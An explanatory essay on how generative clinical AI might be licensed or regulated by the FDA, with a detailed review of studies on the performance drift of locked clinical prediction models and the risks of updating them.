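In November 2025 Eric Bressman and three co-authors proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that generative AI should need a licence to practise. According to a summary by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health policy institute where Bressman is a senior fellow, an AI system would first take national examinations in each skill it needs. It would then work under supervision in accredited health systems, much as doctors do in their years of residency after medical school. Its licence would specify its tasks, patients and degree of autonomy. Hospitals could set narrower limits and switch the system off if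 its results were poor. The developer would repeat the tests every year with updated questions, and a licensing board could demand a fix or suspend the licence.

Liability would shift as the system gained independence. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for a system with a restricted licence or a high-risk task, and the developer for one that worked more independently on lower-risk tasks.

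In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) argues that device regulation suits software with a narrow use, such as reading CT scans, but that a generative model that can interpret laboratory results, adjust doses and counsel patients looks more like a practitioner. Bressman also points to the late nineteenth century, when American patients had to choose among unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. States began to license doctors, and the Flexner Report of 1910, a survey of North American medical schools, led to common standards of training. Bressman sees a similar disorder in pilot programs such as Utah's, where companies set their own benchmarks and promise to study performance later.

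This history is a good argument for common standards, but a device regulator could set them too. Bressman accepts that the FDA might run the scheme.

In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel start from the shortage of doctors. Bergman told Penn LDI that AI assistance can only help the existing workforce do more, so closing a gap of tens of thousands of physicians would take systems that work with little or no supervision. In Bergman's example, a rural clinic has lost most or all of its doctors. An AI system would have to match the median score of recent candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, then see a set number of patients at the clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe alone. The licence would lapse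 after a year or two unless a new federal office renewed it.

A patient who would otherwise wait weeks because of the shortage may be better off with an imperfect AI consultation, even though the shortage does not make the AI system any safer. But supervision would be hardest in the clinics that are short of staff, and the reviewing clinicians would probably have to work remotely.

Licensing could also be used to open the market. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a think tank's model bill for US states, would require two-thirds of the licensing board to approve any rule restricting what AI may do or limiting market entry. On a nine-member board, four members could block such a rule. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, another model bill, would let one category of AI diagnose, treat or prescribe without human supervision of each case. In AFT's *Healthcare workers warn*,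 an article from an American trade union, nurses and physicians oppose the Cicero bill because they fear it would weaken protections for patients.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper that applies ideas from doctors' training within device regulation. The paper contains 26 questions and sets no policy. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

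MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised no generative AI devices, and there is no clear evidence that it has authorised one since. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc in which a language model talks to patients, fixed rules operate behind the conversation, and a clinician supervises. The two accounts conflict, unless the FDA does not count a product whose language model only handles the conversation.

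The paper classifies each function of a product by its level of autonomy (informing, recommending, acting under supervision or acting alone) and by the harm a wrong output could do, from limited to severe. Three of the paper's examples, as Innolitics reports them, show how the two combine.

| Function | Autonomy | Harm from a wrong output | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suggest hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash** | Recommends | Limited | The rash itches for longer |
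| **Advise a patient with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department** | Recommends | Severe | A heart attack goes untreated |
| **Prescribe antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat with no clinician involved** | Acts alone | Lower than for starting clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke | The patient is allergic to the drug |

The first two functions have the same autonomy but very different risks. The FDA may therefore want much more evidence for the advice on chest pain, even though the patient still decides whether to follow it.

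Adding "talk to your doctor" to a specific instruction would not lower a product's place on the autonomy axis. The paper also treats both too much caution and too little as harmful. An assistant that sends everyone to hospital would never miss a heart attack, but it would cause needless worry and fill emergency departments. The law firm WSGR notes that a function that only informs can still carry a high risk if users cannot check the result, as with software that takes a measurement from a complex signal.

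### Examinations, then clinical work

Before sale, a product would first go through benchmarking, a large set of standard tests that involve no patient care. The FDA lists ten abilities in four groups, and a maker would test those that matter for its product.

| Group | Abilities | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | Recognising emergencies; staying within the intended use; admitting uncertainty | Reassuring a patient whose symptoms are getting worse |
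| **Clinical proficiency** | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculation; communication | Working out a dose without allowing for poor kidney function |
| **Generalisability** | Giving consistent answers; working equally well for different groups | Changing its advice when a patient rewords the same symptoms |
| **Agentic ability**, for systems that carry out several steps | Planning safely, noticing faulty tools and pausing for human approval | Taking an irreversible step without asking |

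An assistant would also fail if it refused too many reasonable questions. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the paper as saying that the test would cover the final product and "not the foundation model standing alone", because the prompt, documents and guardrails also affect the answers.

The maker would set the pass marks in advance, and experts independent of both the maker and the model's developer would judge the answers. A language model could also be the judge if it met the same standard of independence. That would make large tests affordable, but a judge trained on similar data may make the same mistakes as the product. Innolitics recommends checking the judge against human experts on a sample of cases.

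The FDA acknowledges another weakness of published tests. The questions may have been in a foundation model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorisation. The agency asks whether independent organisations could keep secret test sets.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, would put the product in real or realistic conditions. The FDA describes five methods, with increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

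1. The maker runs the product on records of past patients.
2. The product works alongside normal care, but staff do not see its outputs (shadow deployment).
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge its performance on real cases.
5. Researchers run a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Not every product would need a prospective study. The maker would choose a method to suit the product's risk.

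The FDA has not settled how good a product has to be. It suggests comparing an assistant's answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with those of a median clinician. If a product only matched the median, about half of clinicians would still be better. The agency also asks whether to sometimes compare the product with what patients would get without it, such as a delayed appointment or no treatment. A weak product could pass that test in a clinic with no specialist and then spread to hospitals that have several, so the result should limit where the maker can sell it.

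### Re-testing, updates and master files

After release, the maker could repeat the benchmark tests on a schedule and whenever a component changed. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. Software could monitor for performance drift as patients, data or the underlying model changed. The FDA asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of this work, and how to evaluate them.

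The maker could use the test results from before the sale as a baseline for later changes. If it rewrote the prompt, for example, it could run the same tests again and compare the results. Arnold & Porter describe a range of controls, from recording a change in the maker's own quality system to getting the FDA's authorisation before making it. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could cover some of the changes in between, if the maker can foresee them.

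When a product is built on another company's foundation model, the model's supplier could voluntarily submit a confidential file to the FDA, which the agency calls a master file. It could cover the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

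The FDA recognises that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A supplier that earns little of its revenue from medical customers may not bother to do so. Innolitics hopes that suppliers will compete for those customers by publishing more, which seems plausible only if device makers can easily switch models.

The paper's questions on agents concern systems that plan and carry out several steps, often with other software. Some, such as agents that write up notes or contact patients about appointments, may not be medical devices. An agent that controls another device or takes a clinically significant action could be one. The FDA asks how autonomy, the use of outside tools and chains of related actions should affect the standard an agent has to meet. Small error rates can add up over a chain. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent,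 it will complete ten steps without a mistake only 82% of the time. Testing each step separately would therefore make the agent seem more reliable than it is.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should sometimes accept more uncertainty about a product before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies build and test AI devices and so has an interest in the answer, strongly supports this approach. It argues that a study before sale examines one version on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted.

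A simple calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation in 2,000. A test of 1,000 conversations before sale would have about a 60% chance of finding no dangerous advice. If patients then had 50,000 conversations a month with the assistant, about 25 a month would contain dangerous advice, so evidence of the problem would soon exist.

Somebody would still have to find the problem. Clinicians who reviewed 500 random conversations a month would find a dangerous one about every four months, by which time about 100 patients would have received dangerous advice. Reviewing every conversation that mentioned chest pain might reveal the problem sooner, but only if someone thought to look there. The trade is therefore much easier to defend for advice on rashes than on chest pain.

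The regulator would also lose some leverage, because it can withhold authorisation until the evidence is good enough, but once the device is on sale the maker already has customers. Lenz suggests that the FDA may need new legal powers for the monitoring it describes. Lenz adds that FDA guidance already lets post-release data fill some evidence gaps for other devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice.

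A licence that expires, as Bergman and colleagues propose, would give the FDA back some leverage, because the maker would have to produce the monitoring results to stay on the market. Without some such requirement, the FDA would be giving up evidence now in exchange for only a promise that the maker will provide it later.

### More than 500 comments

The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500, with a wide variety of advice. Reuter (2026) writes in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

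Provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these products because, they say, developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This conflicts with Bressman's plan, under which a supervising clinician and hospital would be liable for high-risk functions. The providers' argument is reasonable for faults in the model, which a doctor cannot inspect, but weaker when a hospital uses a product for the wrong patients or ignores a warning. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well and hospitals should vet them and use them responsibly. Owens welcomed the paper's attention to monitoring, since current standards are "still looser than they should be".

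The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples for placing products on them. It warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. It also argues against assuming that products for patients are riskier than those for professionals. For instance, a tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment is less dangerous than one that recommends changing a medicine today.

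The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" because it thinks the word could imply that a system has general, human-like ability. It would prefer makers to test specific tasks and report where a product fails. The warning about wording is sensible, but the two sides differ little in substance, since most of the FDA's ten abilities are already fairly specific.

Luis Gil Abinader, policy director of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that the group wants tighter oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even those not marketed for health. The discussion paper covers only products that meet the legal definition of a medical device, so it would exclude many of those chatbots.

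Similar divisions appeared in 2025, when the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in use. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups thought reporting was the manufacturers' job, and device companies opposed new requirements. The American Hospital Association suggested, according to 24x7, that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance. The FDA is now considering a similar arrangement, but it will not satisfy patients if companies accept faster clearance and resist the reporting.

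Lawyers have questioned the paper's language and its legal basis. Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Lenz wanted the FDA to explain first how a maker should write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Covington notes that the paper does not link positions on the two axes to existing device classes or to specific amounts of evidence. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so a product that resembles both could face two regulators with different rules.

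### How far AI resembles a doctor

Unlike a doctor who has passed an examination, an AI assistant that has passed its tests may be a different product the next day, because its supplier can replace the foundation model overnight. Supporters of licensing can reply that the licence should apply to a particular version, and that any replacement should be tested again. In 2024 Innolitics proposed repeating a product's performance test every night to catch unannounced changes by the supplier.

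This would work for large changes if the test was big enough. Suppose an assistant recognises 98% of emergencies and a new model recognises only 95%. The new model would miss only one or two more emergencies on a test with 50, which could easily be chance, but about 30 more on a test with 1,000, which would be hard to overlook. Even a large test would miss changes in abilities it did not cover, and it would detect other changes only after patients had begun to use the new model. A contract that stops the supplier from switching versions without notice would be better protection.

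An AI system's errors also spread further than a doctor's. A doctor who is wrong about a drug harms their own patients, and a colleague may notice, whereas an AI assistant could repeat the same error at every clinic that uses it. Suspending the assistant's licence would stop the harm everywhere but would also leave clinics like the rural one in Bergman's example without a replacement.

The scale could, however, make rare errors easier to detect. A single doctor might take years to make a 1-in-2,000 error often enough for anyone to see a pattern, whereas an assistant used at many sites could do so in weeks. If hospitals pooled their reports, the maker could find the fault and correct every copy. Bressman and colleagues propose a public database of disciplined models, which would help hospitals learn of faults found elsewhere. Starting with a few supervised sites would also limit the number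 of patients affected by an early mistake.

It is less clear who would hold the licence. One company may supply the foundation model, another adapt it and a third add tools. In their editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call Bressman's proposal a "clever thought experiment" but question who would be responsible and whether regulators would have enough expertise. Under the FDA's approach, the company that sells the finished device stays responsible, even if it lacks information from the other companies.

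The comparison between AI and doctors is weakest on examinations. Bressman favours licences but thinks that passing a board-style examination is no longer a meaningful benchmark. A model can answer test questions well and still invent facts, agree too readily with a patient or give unpredictable answers in practice. Bergman's plan nonetheless starts with the medical licensing examination, on which an early version of ChatGPT had reached a passing score by 2023. The examination is unlikely to exclude many current models, so the plan would have to rely mainly on the supervised period to identify unsuitable ones.

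Supervision can reveal problems that an examination misses, and residents also learn from their supervisors' corrections. A locked model stays the same under supervision unless its maker retrains it or changes its instructions, and the new version has not passed the examination. Repeating part of the tests may be enough after a small correction, but after a change of foundation model, the product should probably go back to supervised work.

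## Does a model that never changes stay safe?

A locked model will give the same X-ray the same score in ten years' time, but by then its hospital may have different patients, treatments and scanners. Some locked models became seriously misleading within a few years, while the performance of others hardly changed in a decade. This evidence is more mixed than five radiology societies suggested in a 2024 joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, which said that natural changes in data "will cause AI model performance to degrade over time". The best-known failure, a sepsis alarm in hundreds of US hospitals, performed poorly from the start.

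### Four changes around a fixed model

The patients a model is used on may change. In spring 2020 US hospitals cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that an unchanged sepsis program then raised alarms for a much larger share of patients. When only the mix of patients changes, a model's estimate for each patient can still be right, although staff may have far more alarms to answer. Errors are more likely if the new patients are of a kind rare in the training data. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an urban hospital that buys rural primary care practices.

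The disease a model predicts may become rarer or more common. Among patients in US hospitals for military veterans, the share who developed a sudden kidney injury during their stay fell from 7.7% in 2003 to 6.2% in 2012. A model whose predictions still averaged 7.7% in 2012 would overestimate the risk by about a quarter, even if it ranked patients correctly by risk.

The meaning of a clinical finding may also change over time. A fever in a hospital patient can be a sign of bacterial sepsis, but in 2020 it was often a sign of COVID-19. Statins made older predictions of heart disease inaccurate, because patients with the same risk factors became less likely to have a heart attack. This kind of change can make a model's ranking of patients less accurate, as well as its estimates of risk.

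Finally, the hospital may change how it measures or records the same thing. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and newer blood tests detect much smaller amounts of it. If a laboratory switched to a newer test, a model that treats any detectable troponin as a warning sign would find that sign in many more patients. A new coding system for diagnoses can have the opposite effect, removing a patient's diabetes from the model's inputs.

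### The same program with fewer sick patients

Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 patients a year. At first, 10% of them have the disease. Some years later, better prevention has reduced this to 4%.

| | When 10% have the disease | When 4% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients with the disease** | 100 | 40 |
| **Correct alarms (80% of them)** | 80 | 32 |
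| **Patients without the disease** | 900 | 960 |
| **False alarms (10% of them)** | 90 | 96 |
| **Positive predictive value** | 80 of 170, or 47% | 32 of 128, or 25% |

Nearly half of the program's alarms used to be right, and now a quarter are, though nobody has changed the program. How much this matters depends on what the clinic does after an alarm. If it orders a second blood test, it wastes some money, but if it operates, three in four of the patients who have surgery will not need it. The program also misses fewer patients than before, 8 instead of 20, because fewer patients now have the condition.

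If the program showed a 47% risk for everyone who set off the alarm, that figure would now be nearly double the true risk, and would stay too high until someone recalibrated the program.

The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not. If prevention mostly removed the severe cases that are easiest to recognise, sensitivity would fall too.

### Kidney injury, heart surgery and diagnosis codes

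The figures on kidney injury come from *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). Davis, Lasko and colleagues trained seven models on admissions to the veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on each of the next nine years. The models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the beginning (AUC roughly 0.75), but they all increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same period, the patients became older, and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer.

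The overestimate grew over time in the regression models, which add up weighted inputs, but stayed small in the neural network and in the random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Complex models do not always have this advantage. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated on later patients, while the tree-based models' predictions were slightly too extreme.

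The error was larger for EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study of its predictions for 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The predicted rate rose partly because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. The death rate still fell, and the study's researchers suggest that improvements in care had made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients.

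A surgeon who relied on EuroSCORE in 2011 would have told patients that their risk was nearly three times what it was, and some might have refused an operation they needed. Anyone who checked only how well the score ranked patients by risk would have missed the problem, because its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. The score was already about a third too high when the study began, so not all of the final error was due to ageing during the study.

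Ranking can fail too, especially after a change in how a hospital records its data. In *AI Gone Astray* (2022), Yang, Karstens and colleagues built sepsis models from the records of about 50,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. Some models used the same types of input as the commercial sepsis program from Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software. Others used only age and six vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature. They trained the models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients. In October 2015 the hospital switched from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases to the tenth, which uses different codes for the same diagnoses.

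The table gives the AUC of the neural networks.

| Inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Epic's types of input** | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| **The same, without diagnosis codes** | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| **Age and vital signs** | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

By the last period, the model with diagnosis codes was little better than guessing. Its training data contained only the old codes, so it could not use the new ones. The codes had added almost nothing to begin with. When the researchers mixed patients from all years and split them at random for training and testing, the network scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. A developer who used this common test would have had no warning of the decline, because the training data would have included both sets of codes.

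The coding switch does not explain all of the apparent decay, since a simpler regression model lost about 0.08 whether or not it used the codes. The hospital was also taking fewer samples to test for infection early in a patient's stay, and the study's definition of sepsis depended partly on when staff took these samples. The average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission. Some of the apparent decay may therefore reflect a change in what counted as sepsis.

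The same hospital had replaced its intensive care record software in 2008. *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018) found that models predicting deaths in intensive care lost less accuracy over time if developers first grouped inputs by medical meaning. For example, a database may store blood pressure under several labels, and grouping them lets a model use a reading whichever label the software gives it.

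Equipment can matter as much as coding. Van Calster and colleagues cite a program that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. It dropped to 0.52 when the patients were also matched on the scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray. The program had relied heavily on clues about how the hospital worked, and new scanners could suddenly remove those clues.

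### The Epic sepsis model was poor from the start

In 2018 Epic released a sepsis program that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version had fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so it was a locked model. The best-known evidence against it has little to do with the model's age, although writers on ageing models often cite its failure.

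*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed two in three of these cases (1,709). It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, about 12% of which involved sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group for whom a warning would have been most useful.

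Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary. It had also dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A program can do well on that test by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which helps the doctor little. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and left out scores from after a clinician had acted.

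Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Either way, the program had been on the market for about a year, and the same test before its release would probably have revealed the same weakness. Its accuracy also varied between hospitals during the same period. Researchers who studied nine hospitals in one network concluded that such programs may be most useful where patients are less severely ill, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

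When the pandemic began, the program also started raising alarms for a larger share of patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted its alarms at 24 hospitals in four US health systems. It raised alarms for 953 of 10,159 patients a day (9%) three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, and for 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) three weeks after. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alarms, and the hospital switched the alarms off in April 2020.

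Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that made this decision, blame dataset shift, saying that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues are more cautious, because they did not measure whether the alarms were correct. Cancelled operations had kept many healthier patients out of hospital. Even if none of those patients would have had an alarm, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alarms only to 14%, so more than half of the increase must have another cause. The remaining patients may have been sicker, the program may have become less accurate, or both, and we cannot tell which from the number of alarms alone.

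Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. Across the health systems, the new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to detect 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alarms were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's.

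Some of the new version's advantage may be artificial. Only the new version sent alarms to staff, and an alarm could prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis. It also cannot give reliable scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the definition before then, and the study left them out.

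By August 2025, four years after the Michigan evaluation, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. The original's results in the 2026 study do not suggest that it had become much worse since 2019, though the two studies defined sepsis differently. For patients at hospitals still using it, the continued use of a weak model is probably a greater danger than the model getting worse.

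### What happens when a model goes live

A model can also lose accuracy on its first day in use because live data differ from the research data its developers tested it on. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured this loss with a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea in hospital patients. They trained it on Michigan patients from 2013 to 2017. On stored records from 2019–2020, its AUC was 0.778. They then ran it live for a year on 26,864 hospital stays, without showing doctors the scores. Its AUC fell to 0.767, and its Brier score worsened from 0.163 to 0.189.

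To find the cause, the researchers waited until the live year's records had reached the research database and ran the model on them again. The patients were the same in both runs, so any difference between the results had to come from the data. For example, a nurse may enter a blood pressure reading hours late and backdate it. The stored record then shows the reading as entered on time, but it was missing when the live model ran. Such differences accounted for most of the gap, and changes in patients and care for little of it. A simple comparison of results before and after launch would have made the whole gap look like decay.

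*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), one of the few recent studies of models in live use, followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The slope in the table is b in the recalibration formula, and a value below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme.

| What the system predicts | AUC before release | First six months | Later | Slope before release | First six months | Later |
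|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transfer to intensive care** | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| **Sepsis** | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| **Diagnosis in specialist clinics** | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| **Poor outcome within 30 days of a scan** | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The fall in the first six months could be a launch effect like the one in Michigan. The further fall after that is better evidence of decay, and it affected all four systems. As in the kidney study, calibration generally worsened more than ranking. Calibration worsened most when inputs were missing or late, such as laboratory results that were still pending when the model ran. This worsening was much less strongly linked to changes in patient demographics. The study has a single author and does not name the systems, so other researchers will find it hard to check.

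*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out that most research on ageing models uses registries or research databases instead of predictions from live systems. These studies can miss faults in a hospital's data feed, so they may make fixed models look more stable than they are.

### Models that stayed accurate for years

Some fixed models have kept performing well for years, at least on stored records. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) used records from public hospitals in Hong Kong to predict deaths in intensive care. The researchers trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The 2008 model had an AUC of 0.852, the 2017 model had 0.878, and the best, the 2013 model, had 0.881. The oldest model was therefore less than 0.03 below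 the best, although AUC does not measure whether the predicted risks were still accurate.

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, also examined calibration. They built models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at each of two German hospitals and tested all six on later patients, up to 2021. No model's AUC changed significantly from year to year, even during the pandemic. The kidney models also stayed well calibrated. Calibration drifted somewhat in the sepsis models at both hospitals and the delirium model at one, but the researchers found no significant loss of clinical benefit.

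One hospital's sepsis model would have raised alarms for 12% of patients in 2018 and 17% in 2021, although sepsis was no more common and the AUC had barely changed. The researchers think this was probably because patients' records had come to contain more observations. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a health software company. They scored each patient at the end of the stay, when far more information was available than a doctor would have had when deciding on treatment.

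Heart rate and temperature mean much the same after a change of coding system, which helps to explain why Yang and colleagues' vital-sign network lost so little performance. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest that a model's stability also depends on how its outcome is defined. They identified kidney injury from laboratory values, but sepsis and delirium from the hospital's discharge codes, which are more likely to change with coding policy.

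Whether the rate of the disease stays steady also matters. At one German hospital, kidney injury affected about 25% of patients in every test year, and the model there stayed well calibrated. At the veterans' hospitals, where kidney injury became less common over nine years, every model drifted. Developers can choose durable inputs, but they cannot control how common a disease will be.

A stable model can also be less accurate than the alternatives, so a hospital that chose a model only for its stability could end up with the one that performs worst for its patients. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared ways of training models on one US health system's records and measured how fast their performance declined at another, Duke in North Carolina. A model trained on a single year's data lost 11.5% of its performance within two years. One designed to cope with the worst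 case lost only 1.8% in eight years, but it had the lowest worst-case AUC of the methods compared, 0.73.

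## Do updates make clinical AI safer?

New versions of clinical models often predict better than old ones. Updated models did better than locked ones on the San Francisco and Toronto records, and newer releases of Transpara and Epic's sepsis program did better than older ones on the same patients. But better predictions do not guarantee better care. Ideally, a hospital would run a randomised trial of each new version to find out whether patients fare better with it, but few could afford to. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) note that evidence about the effects of updates is often lacking, and work out when an earlier trial can put limits on the effect of a version it did not include.

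The benefit of an update also depends on which patients' data developers use for retraining. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, used glucose records from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks would bring repeated episodes of very high glucose. They divided the patients into six groups by date. A model trained on the first group and never updated had an average AUC of about 0.61, and retraining on all earlier patients raised this to 0.65. Retraining on only the most recent group brought no improvement. Retraining on a random sample of all the earlier records, about as large as one group, gave an AUC of 0.64, so a mix of periods seems to have mattered more than the amount of data.

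Even the best of these models was weak, and retraining reversed up to 7% of the predictions from one version to the next. Among patients from lower-income households, 5.4% had more than a fifth of their predictions change, compared with 3.6% of patients from higher-income households. This small difference would not have been visible in the average AUC.

### Alarms that prevent what they predict

Suppose patients with a certain pattern of test results have a 30% risk of dying, and a model raises an alarm at any risk above 20%. Doctors respond to the alarm with early treatment, which halves the risk. Of the next 1,000 such patients, 150 die instead of 300. The maker then retrains the model on these records. The retrained model estimates their risk at 15%, below the threshold, so the alarm stops. Doctors no longer treat these patients early, and 300 of the next 1,000 die.

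The retrained model's predictions match what happened to these patients, but doctors need to know what would happen without treatment. A locked model would have kept alerting them. It would look badly calibrated, because it predicts a 30% risk of death and only 15% of patients die, so a statistician might recalibrate it and cause the same harm. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for any risk score that already guides treatment.

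*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated such feedback loops with the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one experiment, a model predicted which intensive care patients at a Boston hospital would die. The researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one and simulated using it in the next. They changed some deaths in that next period to survivals, as if a correct alarm had saved the patient, and retrained the model on the altered records.

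They first assumed that only 5% of correct alarms saved the patient's life. After one round of retraining, the AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model retrained on unaltered records. With the threshold set to detect 90% of deaths, specificity was 27% instead of 44%, so nearly three in four survivors would have set off an alarm. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the example above.

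Part of this loss may have another cause. Vaid and colleagues also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly classified as safe, to represent neglect of such patients. When alarms save few people, these extra deaths could make up a large part of the altered records.

The researchers tried leaving out patients whose alarms had led to treatment, and they also tried giving the model a record of who those patients were. Neither remedy fully repaired the damage.

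One program can also spoil the data used to train another. In the New York records, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed a sudden kidney injury. When a simulated kidney alarm prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records. A new model trained on these records to predict death had a specificity of 54%, compared with 63% without the kidney alarm. A hospital that never retrains its kidney program could still have this problem when it builds or buys another model. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* calls such models "victims of their own success" and stresses the need to track which patients a prediction has affected.

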